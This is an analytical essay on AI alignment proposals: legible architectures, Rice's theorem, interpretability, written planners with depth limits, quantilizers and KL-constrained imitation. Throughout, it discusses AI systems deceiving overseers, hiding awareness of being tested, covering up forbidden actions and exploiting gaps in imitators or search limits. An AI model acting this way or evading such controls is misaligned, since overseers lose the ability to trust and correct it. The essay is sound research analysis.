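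Even a full list of procedures could leave out what matters most for safety. A commenter on Mayer's proposal imagined explaining how somebody gets a sofa through a doorway. One faculty recognises the sofa, another rotates its shape, and a third plans the movements. This explanation leaves out how the person acquired the concept of a sofa, where the wish not to damage the door comes from, and how that wish guides the movements. Mayer agreed, and said his main problem is how a mind can build a model of the world. Solving that problem would explain the concept of a sofa, but not the wish to avoid damaging the door.

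### What was wrong with inscrutable numbers

In 2025, Byrnes asked other forum members to help him interpret a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment. The tweet was about whether humans could align an AI made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky considered using these numbers a bad decision, but he couldn't see an alternative. If the problem is the number format, an unlabelled causal graph with 175 billion arrows is no better. If the problem is the quantity, 175,000 parameters might be manageable, but that seems too few to model the world when the average adult knows 20,000 words and even the rule about tyres has exceptions for mud.

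Several replies described a system that is readable at a higher level. One commenter imagined a learning algorithm that stores concepts in a known format, with a known job for each, even if there are a billion of them. Another imagined separate modules for forming beliefs, choosing actions and scoring results, which people could prove theorems about. A third said that before language models, researchers had assumed a system's way of deciding would be separate from its concepts, would be short enough to understand, and would get closer to an ideal theory as the system improved. In a language model, the same weights store the knowledge and produce the decisions, and scaling the model up makes its decisions harder to follow.

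The closest precedent for Mayer's position is a plan that another commenter traced to Yudkowsky's institute around 2006. Researchers would first find a mathematical procedure that would let an AI improve itself while provably keeping its original goals. They would then write good goals into a weak system and let it improve itself. They wouldn't need to be able to read the final system, because the proof would cover every change along the way. The commenter called the plan wildly over-optimistic, and another thought it could work only with an AI strong enough to help with the proofs.

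One commenter thought that inscrutable numbers were unavoidable. Programmers in the 1980s tried to encode knowledge as definitions and rules, and in the 1990s researchers in language and vision found that linear algebra worked far better. Images and sounds are large sets of numbers, and recognising them means weighing many pieces of evidence at once. Somebody replied that if the rule-based method is less likely to kill everyone, people could agree to use it even though it works worse. That is a fair objection to the word "unavoidable", but it helps only if the rule-based method can do the job at all.

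Another commenter started from the engineering rule of thumb that people make a complicated thing secure by restricting how they build it, rather than building it by arbitrary methods and trying to secure it later. A programmer can often prove a program secure quite easily if it's written in a good formal language, but may struggle to prove even modest things about an unknown program downloaded as raw machine code. So there may be methods that reliably produce harmless thinking, although nobody can prove 175 billion arbitrary numbers safe.

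This reading answers Byrnes's objection better than the others. A reply refined the reading by describing the weights as the product of a learning algorithm with no known invariants that matter for security. An *invariant* is a property that stays true through every step of a process. People can read and understand every line of backpropagation and still know of no invariant that would rule out a dishonest trained network.

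One exchange in the thread showed that restricting how a program is built does not prevent every mistake. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, a visitor who types a command can make the database run it. Programmers introduce this flaw by accident, even in code they write by hand. But they can rule out the whole class of flaws by always sending the visitor's text separately from the command, without having to predict what anyone will type.

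### What no checker can do

Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, limits what we can check about a program afterwards. No program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the following short proof.

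Suppose somebody has a perfect checker for one behaviour, such as ever sending a particular false report. Let D be a program that does send it. Now take any program x and any input w, and write a new program M with two instructions:

1. Run x on w.
2. If that ever finishes, do what D does.

If x stops on w, M then sends the false report. If x runs for ever, M never reaches the second instruction and sends nothing. Checking M would therefore reveal whether x stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can find this out for every x and w. His argument resembles Legg's against predictors, because if a perfect test for stopping existed, somebody could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite. So the perfect checker can't exist. The same proof covers good behaviour, because a checker for a property is also a checker for its absence.

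Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to AI. They treat alignment as a condition on a model's outputs given its inputs, and conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model meets it. They therefore want the architecture to guarantee alignment, rather than have developers impose it on a finished model. They also want a constraint that ensures the model always reaches a final state in finitely many steps.

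Their conclusion is plausible, but Rice's theorem gives it only limited support. The theorem is about every possible program, while developers have to check only their own system. They can use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and refuse to run anything it does not approve. They can also limit themselves to kinds of program that are easier to check. The addition network is an extreme case, because a computer can run all 12,769 questions and confirm that every answer is right, even if nobody knows about the circles.

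A language model's forward pass also always finishes, and if the length of its input is limited, there are finitely many inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to check. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model can run indefinitely with unlimited memory.

Melo and colleagues' requirement that the system must stop does little on its own. A solar-cell system that lies to the laboratory's director and then stops would satisfy it. Stopping also doesn't make every question about a program decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run x on w for n steps, and report whether x has finished. This program always stops, but deciding whether it reports "yes" for some n is Turing's halting problem.

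Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies so broadly. He develops a formal account of traits such as being contained or moral, and finds that the theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has them, so deciding this may be possible. One reason to be cautious about applying the theorem broadly is that it covers only what a program computes, and whether a machine is contained also depends on its surroundings.

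A short program can be very hard to check even when no theorem rules out checking it. The commenter who argued for restricting construction gave the Collatz conjecture as an example. It concerns a program that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, the program gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. When the commenter wrote in 2025, nobody had proved that every starting number reaches 1.

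Another commenter objected that mathematicians had proved a good deal about the problem, such as that for large enough n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers up to n reach 1. Someone else added that computers had confirmed the conjecture up to 2⁷¹, so it holds for any starting number that fits in the usual 64 bits. This helps the commenter's argument, because restricting the inputs turns an open problem into a settled one. A programmer could also cap the loop at 10,000 steps. The program would then clearly stop, although it might stop too early for a number that would have reached 1.

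These examples support building a property in rather than testing for it later, but they all involve properties that people can state exactly, such as stopping. Nobody in the thread proposed an exact definition of honesty that a learning algorithm could preserve at every step.

### How much a fixed inference algorithm restricts

A partly restricted design might still be worth having. A commenter under Wentworth's post accepts that a giant Bayes net would be hard to read but thinks a neural network is much worse. A Bayes net uses a known inference algorithm to combine many local pieces of knowledge into an answer, whereas a neural network's weights can make it do almost any kind of computation. More structure should leave less room for dangerous computations and fewer places to look for them.

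In Wentworth's example of the sprinkler, A is the season, B is rain, C is the sprinkler and D is a wet pavement. To find the probability of rain given a wet pavement, the program calculates

P(B | D) ∝ Σ_A Σ_C P(A) P(B | A) P(C | A) P(D | B, C).

The program multiplies entries from tables and adds up the results over every season and both states of the sprinkler. Learning can change the numbers in the tables, and therefore the answer, but not the calculation. The commenter adds that if researchers opened a neural network and found it doing Bayesian inference over a large Bayes net, they would count that as a huge advance, even if they could not read the net. Someone who builds a Bayes net directly already knows that the system does this kind of inference.

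A reply partly accepted the argument but pointed out that, without the inference algorithm, a Bayes net and a neural network have basically the same structure, since both are circuits made of local connections. If a node's table contains only 0s and 1s, the node can act as a logic gate. For example, D could be true exactly when B and C are both true. Enough such nodes can represent any logic circuit, including one that carries out a plan. A fixed inference algorithm therefore restricts the system much less if learning can add nodes and links without limit. To get the benefit of a fixed algorithm, designers would also have to limit what the net can contain.

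### Predicting what a network will learn

People would need to inspect less if a theory could predict what a network will learn. Shai and colleagues tested such a prediction in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained transformers to predict sequences from random processes whose internal state was hidden from the network. One of these, Mess3, has three hidden states.

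A similar machine makes the prediction easier to follow. It has states A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints a letter, which is the name of its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other names with probability 0.075. Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but can work out how likely each one is by Bayes' rule:

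new belief in state j ∝ P(letter | j) × Σᵢ P(i → j) × (old belief in state i).

At first each state has a probability of one third. After the letter A, the beliefs are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, they become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 mark a point in a triangle, so the belief after each sequence of letters is a point. For Mess3, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. According to the theory, a network trained only to guess the next letter will contain a copy of this fractal. To test this, Shai and colleagues recorded the network's *residual stream*, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, for all inputs at every position. They then looked for a linear projection, which turns each list into a point on a plane, that would match the beliefs. The projection they found closely resembled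 the predicted fractal. Better matches also went with lower prediction error.

This is a real but narrow prediction. It is real because the fractal came from the mathematics of the process and not from the network's weights. It is narrow because, in the machine with three letters, the correct probabilities for the next letter already determine the beliefs, so any good predictor must contain that information somewhere. The surprising part is how simply the network arranged it. Shai and colleagues could also draw the fractal in advance only because they knew the process exactly. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind the text of the internet, so for a language model the theory would predict the general form of the knowledge but not what it is about. Mayer hopes to know the general form of the store, which Byrnes considers the less important part.

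*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment requires a theory of how training data shapes what forms inside a network. Most alignment methods work by choosing the examples or feedback that a model learns from. But two networks that do equally well in training can compute their answers in different ways and then behave differently in a new situation, and testing them on familiar cases would not reveal the difference.

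Their mathematical argument uses *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed to study learning systems such as neural networks. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the cost of the region around a solution u is roughly

n ℓ(u) + λ(u) log n,

and the region with the lowest cost is the most probable. Here ℓ(u) is the average loss, and λ(u), the *local learning coefficient*, measures how complex the solution is. It is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the more accurate solution wins. With less data, a simpler and less accurate solution can win. If the simpler solution has an extra loss of Δℓ and its coefficient is lower by Δλ, it stays ahead as long as

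n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ.

For example, if its loss is higher by 0.001 and its coefficient is lower by 10, it stays ahead until about 117,000 examples.

Suppose developers train a system to be honest with the laboratory's director. Their examples may be good enough that real honesty fits them best, but honesty involves many exceptions and fine distinctions. The rule "tell no lie that the director could catch" gives the same answers in most cases and may be simpler to represent. The system could learn that rule instead, even though the developers specified what they wanted perfectly.

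Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable weights in the Bayesian sense. They cite a study in which small transformers first approached a simpler general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks, as the theory suggests. The addition network went the other way, from memorising to a general method. So the formula explains how training might go wrong, but developers can't yet use it to predict what a particular network will do.

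The theory also partly supports both sides of the dispute. It concerns learning in general, and we can derive it without reading a network's weights. But λ depends on the data as well as on the network, so we could not calculate it from the learning algorithm alone. A theory of intelligence that ignored the world would miss the part that determines whether a network learns honesty or the shortcut.

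Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. They answer that engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but engineers could measure pressure and temperature, while nobody yet knows which measurements would matter for honesty.

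### How much of a network people can read in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to read the result of training directly, and their expectations have changed several times. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how, in 2023, they began to split a network's activity into *features*, combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for single concepts. By 2025, different teams had found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Lie detectors based on features generally did no better than simpler methods. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it could measure progress.

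In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. Cammarata thinks many of them were mostly mistaken in believing that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. In an older image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but at least 99% did after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

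Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

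An automated study in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, points out that the two figures do not measure the same thing. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on what researchers count as one job rather than two. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum writer reports a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The writer expects some of this work to apply to the leading companies' models, but outsiders can't check because the designs are secret.

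If Cammarata is right, the labels that Wentworth and Byrnes found missing are easier to recover than most people expected. That would weaken the case for treating a world model as a black box and reduce the need for Mayer's alternative to neural networks. But a neuron's label does not explain how the network uses that neuron. In the addition network, knowing that a neuron responds to one frequency helps only if you also know how the network combines the circles.

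Another method translates a network's activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must carry. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

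Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to calculate the risk of a catastrophe from the learned algorithm itself, without humans having to read it.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses mainly on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Models have also attacked real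 computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know the models' reasoning at the time.

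## Does a planner that people write and can limit make the system safer?

Even if nobody can read most of what a system has learned, people could still write the part that uses this knowledge to choose actions. In Mayer's design, the planner is ordinary code. It starts from the present situation s and runs the world model M once for each possible action, to get a prediction of what would follow. It then does the same from each predicted situation, and so on for L steps. Finally, it scores the situations it has reached with the value function V and returns the plan a₁, a₂, …, a_L with the highest

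V(M(… M(M(s, a₁), a₂) …, a_L)).

The designers set V, the depth L, and the number of predictions the planner can use before it has to answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' player for Montezuma's Revenge already worked roughly this way, with a separate planner on top of a learned model.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum essay, suggests extracting the world model from an already trained AI, discarding the rest, and perhaps writing a general-purpose search over the model by hand. It argues that such a search is probably fairly simple, since it only draws on knowledge the model already contains, and that writing it would let designers build in careful safeguards. But the essay assumes that people have interpreted the world model first. Mayer leaves the world model a black box, so the safety has to come from the planner and its limits.

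### A search that accepts any target

A commenter on *Goal*, the post in which Mayer proposed his project, argues that designing a search like this would amount to solving inner alignment. Today's training selects a whole network for how well it does on one target, and any search that forms inside the network may optimize for a goal that nobody chose. A search that people write keeps the target separate, so if the designers replace "fraction of sunlight turned into electricity" with "lightness of the panel", the same code looks for lighter panels.

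Another commenter agrees that this would be an advance but thinks it solves only part of the problem. It would avoid *mesa-optimisers*, which are hidden optimisers that form inside a trained network and pursue their own goals, but it would not make the system generalise predictably or keep its generalisations stable as it continues to learn. Suppose the designers of the solar-cell system subtract points for deceiving the laboratory's director. The penalty has to rely on what the system has learned about deception (how to attach a target to learned concepts is a separate problem). If the system learned about deception from examples of false figures, the planner may find a report that loses no points because every figure is true, even though the chart is misleading.

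I would not expect Byrnes to value even the first gain very highly.

He calls an agent hiding inside the world model an exotic failure, and says the risk is very low and designers could easily reduce it further. He worries more about the obvious failure, in which the world model, planner and value function all work as designed and the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic.

In practice, people can also write only part of the search. With 100 possible actions there are 100⁶, or a trillion, plans of six steps, and no planner can try them all. It needs a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of which plans are worth examining, and in a complicated world the system will have to learn that too. For this reason, one commenter in a related discussion, about changing the target of a search found inside a network, expected most of the alignment work to be in the heuristics and subgoals. The reply was that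 a search produces many of its own subgoals, so the right target would shape them as well. That helps with subgoals, but the planner still can't score a plan that its learned heuristic skips entirely.

### Keeping the model and discarding the policy

In 2026, a commenter agreed with Byrnes that an AI trained entirely by reward would be ruthless, but suggested a workaround. Developers could train an agent by reward as usual, discard its *policy* (the part that chooses actions), and use the world model to plan with classical methods such as tree search. The commenter's example was a model that predicts a car and its surroundings 50 times a second over 30 seconds, or 1,500 predictions in a row, without breaking down when somebody tries to fool it. People could also test a suspicious policy inside the model and discard it if the simulation ended with millions dead.

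Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise such an ending. He imagined a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections between them. A plan in this model is a list of a few thousand node numbers, and an inspector could not tell from the list whether people die. He also estimated that a person consults and edits their own world model about five times a second. At that rate, a system would make 144,000 plans in an eight-hour day. An inspector who spent one minute on each would need 300 working days to check them, and by then a competitor who skipped the inspections would be far ahead.

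Byrnes also doubts that the planner can do without a learned policy. A mathematician who tries a proof strategy and fails is less likely to try it on the next similar problem, and Byrnes counts this as learning from reward. The commenter replied that perception sets people apart from current AI, and that the planning methods already exist. Their disagreement was partly about words, because the commenter's "classical methods" included a technique for learning from reward. But if the planner needs that technique, it again has a learned part that influences its choices, and people would have to check that part too.

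The proposal is more convincing for cars than for research. Designers can write much of a car's value function in terms of positions and speeds, which they can measure. The commenter admitted having no example much beyond self-driving, but Byrnes was asking about systems that can found companies or make discoveries on their own.

### What a depth limit does

Mayer's simplest safeguard is to make the planner search less. In *Goal*, he says that if the system is plain code with loops, people can make it "dumber" by running the loops fewer times. He grants that this does not solve the whole problem but calls it a powerful thing to be able to do. He also thinks limiting the depth of a tree search is better than limiting the computing power of a black-box network, because people understand what a depth limit means.

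Byrnes agrees that such a limit would weaken the system, but he objects that nobody knows at what depth a dangerous plan becomes possible, or whether the dangerous plan is longer than the intended one. In the solar-cell case, the dangerous plan could easily be shorter. It might take three steps: exaggerate the early results, collect the director's money, and run five hundred tests. The intended plan might take six: simulate the coatings, make the best ten, test them, study the failures, change the recipe, and test again.

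The planner finds neither plan with a limit of one or two steps, and only the harmful plan with a limit of three to five. With a limit of six or more, it finds both and chooses the harmful one if that scores higher. Every limit that allows the intended plan also allows the harmful one, and lowering the limit from six to five as a precaution removes the intended plan while leaving the harmful one.

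If the harmful plan took nine steps, a limit of six, seven or eight would work. But the designers would have to know both lengths, which can change. Mayer wants his system to discover useful high-level actions for itself, such as "grab object". Once it learns to treat four of the nine steps as a single action, the harmful plan takes only six steps, so a limit of six no longer blocks it.

A depth limit is more useful when people know what counts as a step and how many steps a dangerous plan would take. A chess program that examines every line, but only to a depth of four moves, cannot find a checkmate that takes seven moves. It may still play the first move of that checkmate if it has learned that positions like the one that results tend to be good.

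### Learned knowledge in place of search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far learning can make up for less search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The training used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, which combines a network with a tree search. Jones then varied the size of the search during play. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play to about a fifteenth for the same level of play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. So a program that needed 225 units of computation during play would need about 15 with ten times the training, and about 1 with a hundred times.

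On this evidence, a search limit does not hold a system to a fixed level of ability. People might set the limit after testing a system, and further training might then cancel its effect. Hex has simple rules and Jones used boards of at most 9 × 9, so the exact rate at which training substitutes for search probably does not carry over to other tasks.

A larger experiment in chess had a similar result. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how good each move is. It plays the move with the best prediction, without any hand-written search. In fast games against humans on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Almost every game soon leads to positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't simply have memorised the answers.

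Search still helps a great deal. In a tournament between programs, the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, rated 2292 by itself and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move. With that 566-point gap, the version without search would score about 4% on average against the version with it. Limiting the search therefore weakens the system, as Mayer says. But the transformer that beat strong human players rated only 2299 in the same tournament, so a system weakened this way can still play better than almost any person.

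The transformer's skill came from search, because it was trained on scores that Stockfish 16 produced by searching. Producing them on a single computer would have taken about 8,864 days. Designers who want a search limit to keep working would also have to control what the system learns from earlier searches. Mayer's rule that only the world model may change does not do this, because the system would store the results of those searches in the world model.

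Some language models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, which closely resembles Mayer's lever. It has the same weakness. If further training lets a model solve more problems without written reasoning, a cap on written reasoning limits its ability less.

### Search that nobody wrote

A network may search even if nobody wrote a search procedure for it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's move-choosing network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can examine what the network has stored for each square.

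If Leela looks ahead, the square where its piece will land two turns ahead, after its own move and the opponent's reply, should already affect its choice of move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing Leela's internal numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In a middle layer, replacing the numbers for the future landing square reduced the odds of the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A simple *probe*, a small model trained to read information from a network's activity, could also identify Leela's best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

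These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult puzzles with one clear best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends them to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and reports signs that Leela compares several lines. The seventh move seems close to Leela's limit. Bush and colleagues (2025) also found planning in a network that plays Sokoban.

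A limit in the written planner would not restrict this look-ahead, which happens in the weights. If the learned world model or value function can look seven moves ahead, a planner limited to three moves effectively scores its plans using knowledge of what happens after them. The internal search is also limited, since Leela has only 15 layers and each runs once per position. Designers could keep the learned parts small to limit this search, but the system would also lose knowledge it needs.

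Finding the internal search would not be enough to predict what the system does, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at an earlier layer but gave a different final answer. Many of the right moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. The look-ahead was working normally. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of Leela that predicts the winner rated the position after the right move higher. When the researchers counteracted its later layers' bias toward safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

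A written planner has the advantage that its code returns the best plan it has found, and no later layer can override that choice. The advantage is smaller if a learned heuristic guides the search. In the full Leela engine, the same move-choosing network is used to decide which lines the written search should explore first, so the network's bias against sacrifices can still affect which moves the search examines.

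### Choosing at random among the better plans

Besides limiting how much a planner searches, designers can restrain it by changing the rule it uses to choose actions. Jessica Taylor proposed one such rule, the *quantilizer*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that starts from a distribution of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a human might take. The system ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

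*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one without inspecting any, but someone who searches the heap for the most extreme apple might get the rotten one every time.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up what is left so that it adds to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times likelier:

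Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting as people would. Nobody has to write down c, or even know what it measures, because the bound requires only that c is not negative. The world model affects the ranking, but the bound holds for every possible ranking, including one from a model that is wrong or unreadable. Mayer is looking for this kind of guarantee, one that follows from the written code whatever the system has learned.

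Suppose one in 10,000 of the proposals the laboratory's scientists might make involves deceiving the director. If each deception counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm of following a random proposal is 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the bound is 100 times that, or 0.01. In the worst case, all the deceptive proposals are in the top hundredth, and the system picks one of them 1% of the time. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring proposal might deceive the director every time.

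However, the system can't do much better than the people whose proposals it starts from. Picking the best of 100 random human proposals would work about as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A smaller q allows better plans but weakens the bound, and at q = 0.0001 the bound in this example reaches 1, so it no longer rules anything out. Limited performance may be acceptable for designing a slightly better solar cell, but it is a serious problem for Mayer's narrow task with very large consequences, because hardly any human proposal would accomplish it.

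Repeated choices weaken the bound much faster. If a system makes ten choices with q = 0.1, each step can become 10 times likelier, so a particular sequence of ten can become 10¹⁰ times likelier. Every step might look ordinary even though people would almost never carry out the whole sequence. The designers could instead apply the rule once to complete ten-step plans. That would bring the factor back to 10, but the result would be only roughly as good as the best of ten human plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

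The guarantee also depends on hidden effects never being beneficial. If people choose equally often between two plans, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000, they do no net harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes the plan with the higher visible score, so if that is the harmful one, it does 1,000 units of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of people has any guarantee. The forum article *When to use quantilization* concedes that actions can in general have astronomical benefits or harms, so the assumption that hidden effects are only harmful is probably unrealistic for a fully general system.

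Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and ordinary reward training taught it to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than reward training in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, which was one of those two. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the better demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the proof.

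### When the trusted distribution is a learned imitator

The bound is only as good as D, and nobody has a complete list of what people might do in every situation. In practice, developers would train a model to imitate people and use that. They already do something similar with language models. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further by reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*,

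KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the new system takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the original would. If people never do something and β is a perfect copy of them, then β(a) = 0 and any system that might do it is infinitely far away.

A learned imitator will rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the scientists would never lie to the director, but the imitator was trained on too little of their behavior to rule out lying, so it gives a lie a probability of 0.001. It is still an excellent imitator by the usual standards, but a system that always lies is only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 units from it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same problem and could lie up to 10% of the time.

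Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that more data does not reliably remove this weakness. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible program for predicting people and favours short ones. For any program that has predicted people well so far, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event E happens, then predicts whatever earns the most reward. Observations before E fit both programs equally well, so if the second is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

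A system trained by reward can wait for E and then behave as the second program predicts. Its total divergence from the imitator is limited to roughly Δ bits however long it continues, because after the switch the imitator comes to assign the new behaviour high probability. Δ is small if the reward and the event are easy to describe. Training on more human behaviour raises the complexity of the simplest event still to come, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

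Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The system played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its distance from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 units over a whole conversation. With the limit of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and these empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the distance came from the first few silences, because after several empty lines the original model is also likely to produce another.

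With a limit of 10 units, the system could consistently do what the original model did in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. Silence was still possible within the limit because the imitator gives simple patterns enough probability, and training for reward pushed the system toward it. In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model above the system with the larger limit 89% of the time.

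The experiment supports the claim that a system can exploit simple behaviour that its imitator has not ruled out. It does not show a system waiting for an unusual event and then seizing control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say their model and training were too weak for that. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could run. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that limiting how far a system departs from its imitator's behaviour also limits the harm it can do.

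Changing the measure of distance does not help much. With *total variation*, a common alternative, only the actions that earn the most reward become more likely, even if the imitator is perfect. Cohen and colleagues would instead change the imitator so that it keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of a lie at 0.002, 0.001 and 0, the imitator uses 0. As long as the set includes a correct model of the human, a system that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the human.

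The low probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. It asks less often over time, but it may need help most in new situations, where a planner would also be most valuable. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect that one would avoid catastrophe and perform somewhat better than humans, but might give up much of what a less restricted system could do.

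## Can learning be constrained so that dangerous content never forms?

Limiting a planner doesn't remove anything the system has learned. Designers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge away from the planner, or stop the system from learning it. Mayer has suggested ways to do both without anyone having to read the whole world model.

### Only the concepts a task needs

Mayer thinks someone who knew how a system stores its concepts could write a general algorithm to find the smallest set of concepts a task requires. The system would then use only those concepts. Knowledge of how to manipulate people might still exist in the black box, but the system could not use it in its reasoning. Mayer grants that this would be imperfect but expects it to work for very many problems.

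Much depends on what "requires" means. Let C be all the system's concepts, and let score(S) be the score of the best plan it can find using only a set S of them. The algorithm could then look for

the smallest S ⊆ C such that score(S) ≥ g,

where g is a result that people would be satisfied with. Suppose the system can design a cell that converts 26% of sunlight if it thinks only about crystals and light. If it also thinks about people, it can talk the laboratory's director into paying for more tests and reach 28%. With a target of 26%, the algorithm leaves people out. With a target of 27%, it lets them in.

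The method might work when the target is modest, and people can lower a target without understanding the world model. Byrnes's objection applies when the target is ambitious. Manipulating people is useful for most goals, so the smallest set of concepts that meets an ambitious target will probably include the ones Mayer wants to leave out. Mayer's own example of a task, uploading a human, is an extremely ambitious target.

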